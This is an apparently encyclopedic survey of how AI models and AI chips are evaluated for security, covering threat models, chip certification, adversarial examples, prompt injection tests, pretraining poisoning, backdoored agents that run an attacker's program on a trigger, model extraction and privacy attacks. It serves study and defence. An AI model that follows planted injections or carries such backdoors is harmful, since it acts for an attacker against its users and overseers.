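# Security Evaluation of AI Algorithms and AI Chips

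## What must be trusted when an AI model runs?

Security evaluation of AI means examining and testing AI systems against stated threats. Researchers who evaluate algorithms alter a model's inputs, corrupt its training data or try to extract what it has learned, and measure how often they succeed. Those who evaluate AI accelerators, the chips that companies build or adapt to run machine learning calculations, look for design mistakes, planted circuits and ways to read or disturb a chip while it works. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Both kinds of evaluation are relevant whenever a model runs, because a chip does arithmetic with the numbers that make up the model, and whoever controls the chip can in principle copy those numbers or change the result.

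Few users own that chip. Typically a user sends text to a model developer, which rents machines from a cloud company, which buys them from manufacturers with long supply chains of their own. Any of these parties can supply a part that breaks the security of the whole system. All the parts that could do this are together called the trusted computing base. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the trusted computing base of an ordinary cloud service includes the hardware, the host's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, and the customer's own programs. "Trusted" here means only that the user depends on the part, whether or not anyone has checked it.

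### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a hosted language model to summarise a contract. The text passes through a gateway, which routes requests to one or more models, and then an inference server, the program that feeds requests to the model. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), if the inference server doesn't require a password, a stranger can use up expensive GPU time, copy the model or poison it, and a compromised gateway library can put hostile code in the path of every request. An attacker can therefore read the contract or rewrite its summary without compromising the accelerator.

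The server usually runs in a virtual machine, a computer made of software that shares one physical machine with others. A program called the hypervisor creates these virtual machines and keeps them apart. ANSSI notes that in an ordinary setup, the cloud company can read everything in a virtual machine's memory. That includes the contract and any copy of the model's weights stored there, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. An administrator who can write to that memory can also change what the programs do.

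The next component that must be trusted is the driver, which the operating system uses to send commands to the accelerator. A compromised driver could copy the data passing through it, or make the accelerator run a different calculation from the one the server requested. After the driver comes PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's main processor and its add-on hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the weights cross this connection from main memory to the accelerator's memory when the service starts, unencrypted in most deployments. Anyone tapping the connection at that moment can read the whole model.

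Inside the accelerator, the chip is started and controlled by firmware, low-level software stored in the device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes several small processors that do this work in NVIDIA's H100 GPU. One checks NVIDIA's digital signature on a second processor's firmware, and the second processor then sets up the GPU and manages its resources. Hostile firmware could undo the protections in the layers above it, and it is hard for outsiders to inspect because NVIDIA keeps most of this code closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out what the processors do from patents and the traffic between the driver and the chip.

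The accelerator keeps the weights in its own memory for as long as the service runs and reads them for every answer. Jain and colleagues explain that the weights are stored there as plaintext even on NVIDIA accelerators with confidential computing, which protects data and models during processing in hardware-isolated areas called trusted execution environments (TEEs). These accelerators restrict who may read their memory but don't encrypt it, because decrypting the weights at every step would take too long. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can interpret it without the server's records, because common software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order. An attacker who can write to the memory can change a number that later answers will use. The finished summary then returns to the user by the same route, so it is exposed to each layer again.

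Each of these layers is only as secure as the layers below it, because a breach lower down can bypass a check higher up, according to the industry group paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022). In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) therefore tell users to begin verification at the hardware and work upwards. Osborne (2026) argues in *AI's hidden attack surface* that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without also vouching for the chip it runs on. A trustworthy chip is not enough on its own, however, because it does not protect a server with a weak password.

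### The algorithm, the weights and the software

People use "the model" to refer to several things that an evaluator has to distinguish. The algorithm is the architecture (the model's structure before training) and the training procedure. The weights are the output of training. The software is everything that runs the weights on a chip, from the inference server down to the driver.

A model's weights and the know-how used to build it are very different targets for theft. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, notes that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot, while an engineer can memorise an architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a thief with stolen know-how still needs chips, data and engineers to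 build one. In the paper's example, someone who had stolen the technique of refining language models with human ratings before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. A developer might therefore sensibly protect its weights and its know-how to different standards.

A test of one part of an AI system tells an evaluator little about the others. For example, a test with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output, measures only one set of weights. Training the same architecture on different data produces new weights that the test did not cover. The test also doesn't show whether the inference server requires a password. Even a server with no flaws will run poisoned weights as well as it runs clean ones.

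### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harm under these three headings. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks designers to work out how an attack on each would affect the system around a model. The weights make a good example.

A model's weights are confidential if nobody can read them without permission. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost, at the time, of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer had placed on it. The same machine holds users' private data, and Anthropic,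 which develops the Claude models, treats protecting that data and protecting the model as two separate aspects of confidential computing.

Integrity means that nobody can change the weights without permission. A loss of integrity can be harder to notice than an outage, since an altered model may go on producing fluent answers. Integrity still matters after a developer publishes a model's weights. RAND observes that guarding particular copies against theft is then pointless, but a hospital that downloads the model needs to know that it is running the weights the developer released. The Confidential Computing Consortium separates data integrity from code integrity, and a model needs both, because intact weights don't protect users if someone has replaced the program that does the arithmetic.

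Availability means that authorised users can get answers when they need them. It conflicts with confidentiality. A developer could make theft very hard by keeping the weights on a disconnected machine in a vault, but customers expect the model to be online, and RAND lists that expectation among the constraints on isolating it. Confidential computing does not protect availability, because whoever controls the host can switch it off.

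### Three attackers

A remote user with an account, or perhaps just an internet connection, can send requests and read the replies, which is enough for many attacks on algorithms.

ANSSI explains that tenants renting parts of the same hardware can in principle reach only their own resources, but that faulty isolation may let one gather information about another. A side channel, which is information leaked by timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, may do the same. Jain and colleagues also include the case of a tenant who does not share a server with the victim, but whose GPU is on the same high-speed network between accelerators.

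Someone with physical access to the machine can attach a probe to its PCIe connection. Someone at a supplier might add a hardware trojan (a circuit meant to weaken or control the chip) or copy the secret keys that the manufacturer stores in the chip. ANSSI puts suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them in the same class.

Administrators at the cloud company do not fit neatly into this scheme. They can take over the host's software without touching the hardware, and ANSSI lists them as a separate class. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists them alongside other tenants as people who can leak information about a model and influence its results. The distinction matters less for a user who distrusts the cloud company, since the company probably controls both the administrators' accounts and physical access to the servers.

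### Secure against whom?

An evaluator tests a system against a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker can reach, knows and wants. Without one, "secure" has no definite meaning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sensibly ask what it would take for an organisation to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability, if it wanted to.

Two of the studies above trust different parts of the system, and a defence that works under one set of assumptions may fail under the other. Jain and colleagues trust the serving machine's operating system, drivers and firmware, and are concerned with attackers who tap its wiring or share the machine. Their defence scrambles the layout of the weights in memory so that a thief cannot make sense of a raw copy. Gu and colleagues use NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing, in which the attacker may already control the host's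 operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware. Such an attacker may be able to look up where each piece of the weights went, which would make the scrambling useless even if it worked as designed. Jain and colleagues state that they do not defend against a full takeover of the host.

A buyer similarly can't tell from the phrase "protects against physical attack" which attacks the seller means. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects confidential computing to deal with an attacker who monitors a connection or plugs a device into a port. The consortium excludes long or invasive attacks, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope, and tampering during a processor's manufacture. ANSSI, by contrast, reads the chipmakers' own security targets as excluding all physical attacks. It advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by their cloud company to find a company they trust or to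 buy and guard their own hardware.

The threats also depend on where the chip is used. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, observes in a draft threat model that attackers of embedded devices, meaning computers built into other products, often have the device in their hands, and identifies this as a critical difference from the cloud. Threat models also become outdated. The NCSC holds that complete security against adversaries can never be assured, because their techniques keep changing.

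### Tested, certified, claimed

Security evaluation examines and tests a system against stated threats or requirements. Done well, it produces assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system meets its security requirements. The *security assurance* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the definition "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim holds or will hold. NIST's *System Assurance* entry extends the idea to exploitable flaws inserted deliberately at any time in a system's life, which makes the supply chain relevant. Certification is narrower than assurance and consists of a formal statement by an authorised body that a product met named requirements in a named configuration.

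Three NVIDIA chips show the difference. NVIDIA has entered two of them in the validation process for FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which are the parts of a product that encrypt and sign data and hold keys. An independent laboratory tests the module and sends its report to a government programme headed by NIST, which reviews the report before issuing a certificate.

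By early November 2026, a laboratory had tested a cryptographic module for Vera, the processor that NVIDIA pairs with its Rubin GPUs, but the authority was still reviewing the result. According to NIST's *IUT List* (2026), a module moves from the "under test" list to the "in process" list when the laboratory submits its report. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), from a service that tracks these lists, shows the Vera module in process from 21 August 2026 and under review from 16 September.

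The H100 has FIPS 140 certificate number 5446, at level 2 out of 4, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a statement by NVIDIA's certification consultant, Corsec. The chip joined the "under test" list on 22 February 2024 and was still there in August 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. The official record of such certificates, as in a list from NIST (2025), identifies the module and its vendor, sometimes with exact hardware and firmware versions. It also states that the certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product by NIST or the US or Canadian government.

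NVIDIA claims on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page that its confidential computing preserves the confidentiality and integrity of AI models on Rubin GPUs, and on the older Blackwell and Hopper generations. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't specify an attacker, a firmware version or a laboratory, so a buyer has little to check it against. The certificate for the H100, a Hopper chip, backs up the cryptography on which the claim partly rests. However, a FIPS 140-3 laboratory doesn't test the larger question of whether a model stays secret and unaltered on the chip.

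## How is a machine learning algorithm tested for security weaknesses?

Evaluators test a machine learning model by attacking it, because none of those certificates covers how the model responds to hostile input or what it may have learned from hostile training data. The result is a success rate, such as 12 successes in 1,000 attempts, which means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker the evaluators assumed and how hard that attacker tried.

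*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy and vocabulary for these tests. It replaces guidelines from January 2024, restructures the part on generative AI and adds an index of attacks.

### From threat model to adaptive attack

The evaluator first writes down the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to compromise confidentiality (which they classify under privacy), integrity or availability, or to misuse a generative model by getting it to produce what its developer has forbidden. Capabilities range from control over the training data, source code or weights down to query access, which is all an ordinary remote user has. For the contract summariser, the attacker might be the other party to the contract, who can write anything in it, wants the summary to leave out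 a penalty clause, and knows nothing about the model.

Security researchers call an attacker who knows very little about the model a black-box attacker, and one who knows everything, including the weights and any defences, a white-box attacker. Few real attackers know that much, but evaluators still test against white-box attackers because they are the worst case and because anyone who steals the weights becomes one.

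Next the evaluator picks attacks that fit the threat model and sets the attacker's budget, which limits how far an input may change, how many training documents the attacker may plant, or how many attempts they get, depending on the attack. The budget can greatly affect the measured success rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a model backdoor in a small AI agent. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. With the trigger in the prompt, the agent issued the attacker's command in 50.9% of single attempts. When the attacker had 32 attempts at each prompt against the same agent, at least one worked on 92.7% of prompts.

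Evaluators need to define a successful attack before the test starts, or they will be tempted to adjust the definition afterwards. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read web pages, defines attack success in advance and resets the test environment to the same state before each attempt. Evaluators also need to measure how well the system does its ordinary job, since a model that refuses every request would pass almost any security test.

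Finally, the evaluator repeats the test with attacks designed for the defence in place. Researchers learned to do this after seeing earlier defences fail. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in image recognition, one team got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that language model defences that had passed fixed tests also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

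### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples have the cleanest mathematics of any of these weaknesses. The attacker tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y the right answer, f the model and δ the attacker's change to the input. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the budget. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase it.

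The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets an attacker change one pixel a lot or many pixels a little.

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, whenever the total change exceeds the allowed limit, replaces it with the nearest change within that limit. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial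 inputs against it, and try them on the target. This often works, apparently because different models learn similar boundaries between classes.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that the tested attack missed.

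Real attackers don't keep to the mathematical limit on how much an input may change either. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images, rather than solving an optimisation problem. Cropping a logo changes many pixels by a large amount, so a test that allows only small changes would never include it.

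Text is even harder to test, because a word cannot be changed by 1%. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden term in plain English but answers when the user draws the term as a picture made of keyboard characters, even though the two prompts mean the same thing. An evaluator of a language model therefore searches over wordings and limits the number of attempts.

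### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone puts hostile instructions into the text that a language model reads. The user may type them, or a third party may hide them in a web page, email or contract that the user gives the model. To test an agent, evaluators give it ordinary tasks and plant instructions in the material it has to read. They record how many of the tasks it completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which it follows the planted instructions.

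Testing with a fixed list of injections understates the danger. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, an open model, the average success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against several of the defences that looked strongest on the fixed test, so a buyer who ranked products by that test could easily have picked one of them. Both models are small, and the gap may be different for the largest ones.

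The adaptive attacker in these tests is usually another program. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker first tries the injection already on the page. If that fails, a generator rewrites the injection based on the agent's response. The generator also has to search across different strategies, because repeatedly revising the latest attempt tends to produce many versions of the same idea.

Some newer defences run outside the model and check each action an agent tries to take against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. The attacker knows the rules, and the evaluator records how often the defence fails and how often it asks a human for approval. The second count is useful because people who get too many requests may start approving them without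 reading. In June 2026 it was still an open question whether such defences would withstand a strong attacker who knows the rules.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method that makes agents more resistant to injection, and tests it with an automated attacker that learns from a score. For most combinations of model and defence, the score stayed at zero throughout, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore limits its claims to fixed attacks, because a failed optimisation run is not evidence of adaptive robustness.

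### What do zero successes prove?

Suppose that an evaluator makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

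Larger tests put tighter bounds on an attack's success rate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an adaptive attacker and ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups to extract planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only output filtering withstood the attacks. It uses ordinary program code to check each reply before the user gets it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n rule, that puts the success rate below 0.02%, so a service that received a million such attacks could still leak up to 200 times.

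Even that bound assumes that the attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker builds each attempt on the last, and 15,000 variations on a few bad ideas provide much less information than 15,000 separate ideas. The bound also covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the test, so it does not apply to a more skilled attacker who appears later.

Repeated attempts on the same prompt can be far from independent, as they were with the backdoored agent of Hu and colleagues. If every attempt had an independent 50.9% chance of success, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success on practically every prompt. They did so on only 92.7% of prompts, so the attack must have almost never worked on some prompts and usually worked on others. Testing a few prompts many times each can therefore give badly misleading results, and it is usually better to spread the same number of attempts over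 more prompts.

### Poisoning and model backdoors

To measure poisoning, researchers have to train models with and without the corrupted data and compare the results. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment of this type on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The experiment tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data or just a certain number of documents. The difference is important because larger models train on more data, so only a fixed percentage would get harder to reach as models grow.

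The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights). Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient amount. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or double that. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

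The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about the same. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, followed a similar pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

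This result is limited because producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor persists through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

Hu and colleagues tested a harder case a year later. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, poisoning only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and the hidden behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived post-training with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. Its success rate over 32 attempts rose with model size, from 13.1%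 for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% for the largest.

However, 0.1% of that training set is about half a million documents. In five runs with 250 documents, the success rate was zero. With 2,500 documents, the success rate in the finished agents never exceeded 1.7%. These smaller tests used one training run each, so the percentages are uncertain, but 250 documents clearly aren't enough for every attack. More complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training seems to need far more.

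*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds that an attacker could get documents into a training set by posting comments on web pages. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Half a million documents would require almost 400 million pages, which would be much harder.

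Graf and colleagues also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after post-training. Their poison made a model prefer one company over its rival. About 40% of this effect survived in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, and extrapolating either trend to a leading commercial model would be rash.

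Some attackers may only want to make a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that when a share r of the training data is corrupted, perplexity on clean text rises by a relative amount of roughly C × rᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. General damage therefore depends on the share of bad data, whereas the success of a simple backdoor depends more on the number of bad documents. General damage is also easier to notice because it shows up in ordinary performance tests.

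Backdoors are hard to detect by testing a model's behavior. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and after post-training they never issued the attacker's command on a test set of ordinary requests. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to find it by chance. Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger or identify a backdoored model from its internals, but Vassilev and colleagues note that most are for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern, and that one of them requires training thousands of additional models. They also cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. Evaluators can therefore measure how easily someone could plant a backdoor in a type of model,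 but they can't yet show that a particular model has none.

Inspecting the training data has similar limits. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive defences that filter the data, although mixing in enough trusted clean data weakened the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a case in which clean data made the poisoning more effective. Its training examples were all innocuous lists of numbers. One set answered prompts from a user called Michael, and the other answered prompts from other people or with no name. A model trained on both sets replied to Michael in German, but a model trained on either set alone did not. Without the clean examples, even twenty times as many poisoned ones produced German in at most 4.0% of replies. An evaluator who tested the suspicious examples by themselves would have judged them harmless.

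### Theft of the model and leaks of its training data

In model extraction, an attacker who can only query a model tries to copy it by learning from its outputs. Evaluators measure how often the copy agrees with the original and how many queries the attack took. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact extraction is impossible in general, and even making a functionally equivalent copy can require a prohibitive amount of computation. That is a worst-case result, and researchers have still worked out the weights of some neural networks algebraically. Even an imperfect copy lets an attacker practise white-box attacks. Developers can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but a determined attacker can get around both defences.

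Other attackers seek information about the training data. The standard test is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest method is to guess that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is unusually low. More elaborate methods train "shadow" models with and without the record and compare how they behave.

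Average accuracy is a poor measure of this attack. Suppose half the records in a test were in the training set, and an attacker identifies 1% of that half with certainty but learns nothing about the rest. The attacker's accuracy would be 50.5%, barely better than guessing, even though the attack violated some people's privacy. Good evaluations therefore report how many training records the attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

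Membership inference is one of the few attacks that a defense can provably limit. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the budget for adversarial examples. The attacker's rate of correct hits is therefore at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. With ε = 1 and a 1% false alarm rate, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of the training records.

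Noise reduces accuracy, so in practice organisations choose much larger values of ε. Vassilev and colleagues mention that the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million and so gives no useful limit in the worst case. The actual privacy is probably much better, but evaluators can only find out by attacking the model. They insert artificial records called canaries into the training data and check how well they can detect them in the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues recommend doing this alongside the theoretical analysis. They also point out that differential privacy protects only the training data and offers no guarantee against someone copying the model.

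### A guarantee from noise

For adversarial examples, the best-known guarantee that works on large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around any existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The large amount of random noise is meant to drown out a small malicious change.

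Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ2 size smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the original classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a change of size R could change one pixel by about 163, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 each.

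In the proof for two classes, the attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that give the right answer with probability pA before the shift, Cohen and colleagues find the one for which that probability drops most. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability of answering correctly drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. The result stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA. In the example, a shift of 0.64 takes the worst classifier from 90% "cat" to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

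Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, for 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, or about 15 hours for the 500 images they tested. By the same reasoning as in the 3/n rule, pA could be slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, so the certified radius can't exceed about 4σ.

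| Size of change covered (ℓ2) | Images classified correctly with a guarantee | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that size of change. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls.

The guarantee covers only changes of limited ℓ2 size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certifies regions of other shapes, and several negative results about what smoothing can achieve. A cropped or blurred logo would probably fall outside all of these regions.

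### Attack or proof?

A successful attack shows that a weakness exists and how to reproduce it. Attacks also take relatively little effort and can be tried on any system that the evaluator can query, but if they fail, that only shows that those particular attempts failed. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but the assumptions can be so narrow that a real attacker simply uses an attack the proof doesn't cover.

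Formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to check a network's possible outputs, gives firmer results than smoothing because it doesn't rely on samples, but it too is hard to apply to large networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Later systems handle larger networks, but Vassilev and colleagues still list scale, the computation required and the limited types of arithmetic supported as obstacles.

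Smoothing makes no assumptions about the network's design, so in principle it could work on a large language model. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of the running cost that RAND cited, processing 100,000 noisy copies of a thousand-token prompt would cost $500. The bigger problems are that a language model writes free text, so there is no short list of answers to vote on, and that there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts that matches what they mean. Even if researchers solved both problems, the guarantee would cover only prompts close to one that the evaluator had already tested, and an attacker can write a completely different one.

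Guarantees against poisoning have a similar limit. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models. Each poisoned document falls in one part, so it can change only one vote. Guaranteeing that 250 poisoned documents cannot change the winning answer would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but no developer will train that many copies of a leading language model.

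Apart from the privacy guarantees for training data, evaluators of current language models depend almost entirely on attacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that most defences in the field are used because they appear to work, without any proof of security. This is a good reason to put some of the protection outside the model. Hu and colleagues suggest running agents with as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval for risky commands. A backdoored agent has to issue the attacker's command before it can do any harm, and an ordinary program can block that command without identifying the trigger.

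## What do standards and laws require of algorithm security tests?

A developer that tests its own model can choose the attacks, the attacker's budget and the definition of success. Most standards and laws specify who must test, when, and what documentation must follow. They largely leave the choice of attacks to the tester, although that choice can determine the result.

### China's national standard

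China's standard for these tests, GB/T 42888-2023, sets out how to assess whether machine learning algorithms are secure. The country's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. It covers an algorithm's life from design to decommissioning, and distinguishes technology providers, which develop algorithms, from service providers, which use them to offer a service. For example, a company that trains a face recognition model and sells it to an app developer is a technology provider, and the app developer is a service provider.

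Technology and services each have a chapter that sets out security requirements and then the methods for assessing them. The assessment has five steps: preparing, drawing up a scheme, carrying it out, reaching a conclusion from the results and writing a report.

Two annexes cover recommendation services, one setting out the requirements and the other the assessment methods. "Recommendation" here includes algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, search or filter content, or make scheduling decisions. The annexes are normative, so a provider of such a service can't claim to follow the standard while ignoring them. They fill about half of the standard's 29 pages, judging by the table of contents in State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023), a catalogue entry for the standard.

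The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and English versions of that table of contents translate it both ways. This helps explain why Chinese assessments of algorithm security often cover illegal or harmful content as well as attacks.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so ignoring one does not in itself break the law. The binding duties come from separate regulations, which the lawyer Pan (潘) summarises in *“算”无遗“策”*. A company whose recommendation service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register it with the authorities within ten working days of launch and include a self-assessment of the algorithm. Generative AI services with the same potential also need a security assessment. The Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists an algorithm security self-assessment report among the four main documents to file.

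A company still has to decide what to put in that report. Pan recommends GB/T 42888 as a practical reference and notes that it has two levels of requirements, basic and enhanced. Under its scope clause, regulators can also use it as a reference for their own assessments. Jia (贾), in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, argues that the effect of another non-binding Chinese document, on generative AI, depends on how regulators, companies and outside assessors use it. The same is presumably true of GB/T 42888. Other standards can also extend its reach by citing it. The Internet Society of China's standard on recommendation algorithms, 中国互联网协会's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), cites it as a normative reference, so adopters must also follow the cited provisions.

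### An association standard with numbers

T/CSAS 0030—2025, a voluntary standard published by a professional association in Sichuan province, goes into more detail about the tests. It took effect on 29 December 2025. According to the drafters' explanatory note, 四川省网络空间安全协会's *人工智算法安全评估规范 编制说明* (2025), it builds on the structure and process of GB/T 42888 and extends them to deep learning and large models.

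The standard *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025) treats discriminative algorithms, which sort inputs into categories, separately from generative ones, which produce new text, images or other data. It pairs each requirement with a check. For example, a provider of a discriminative algorithm must control access to the algorithm's weights, and the assessor tests this by trying to open the weights from accounts with different permissions.

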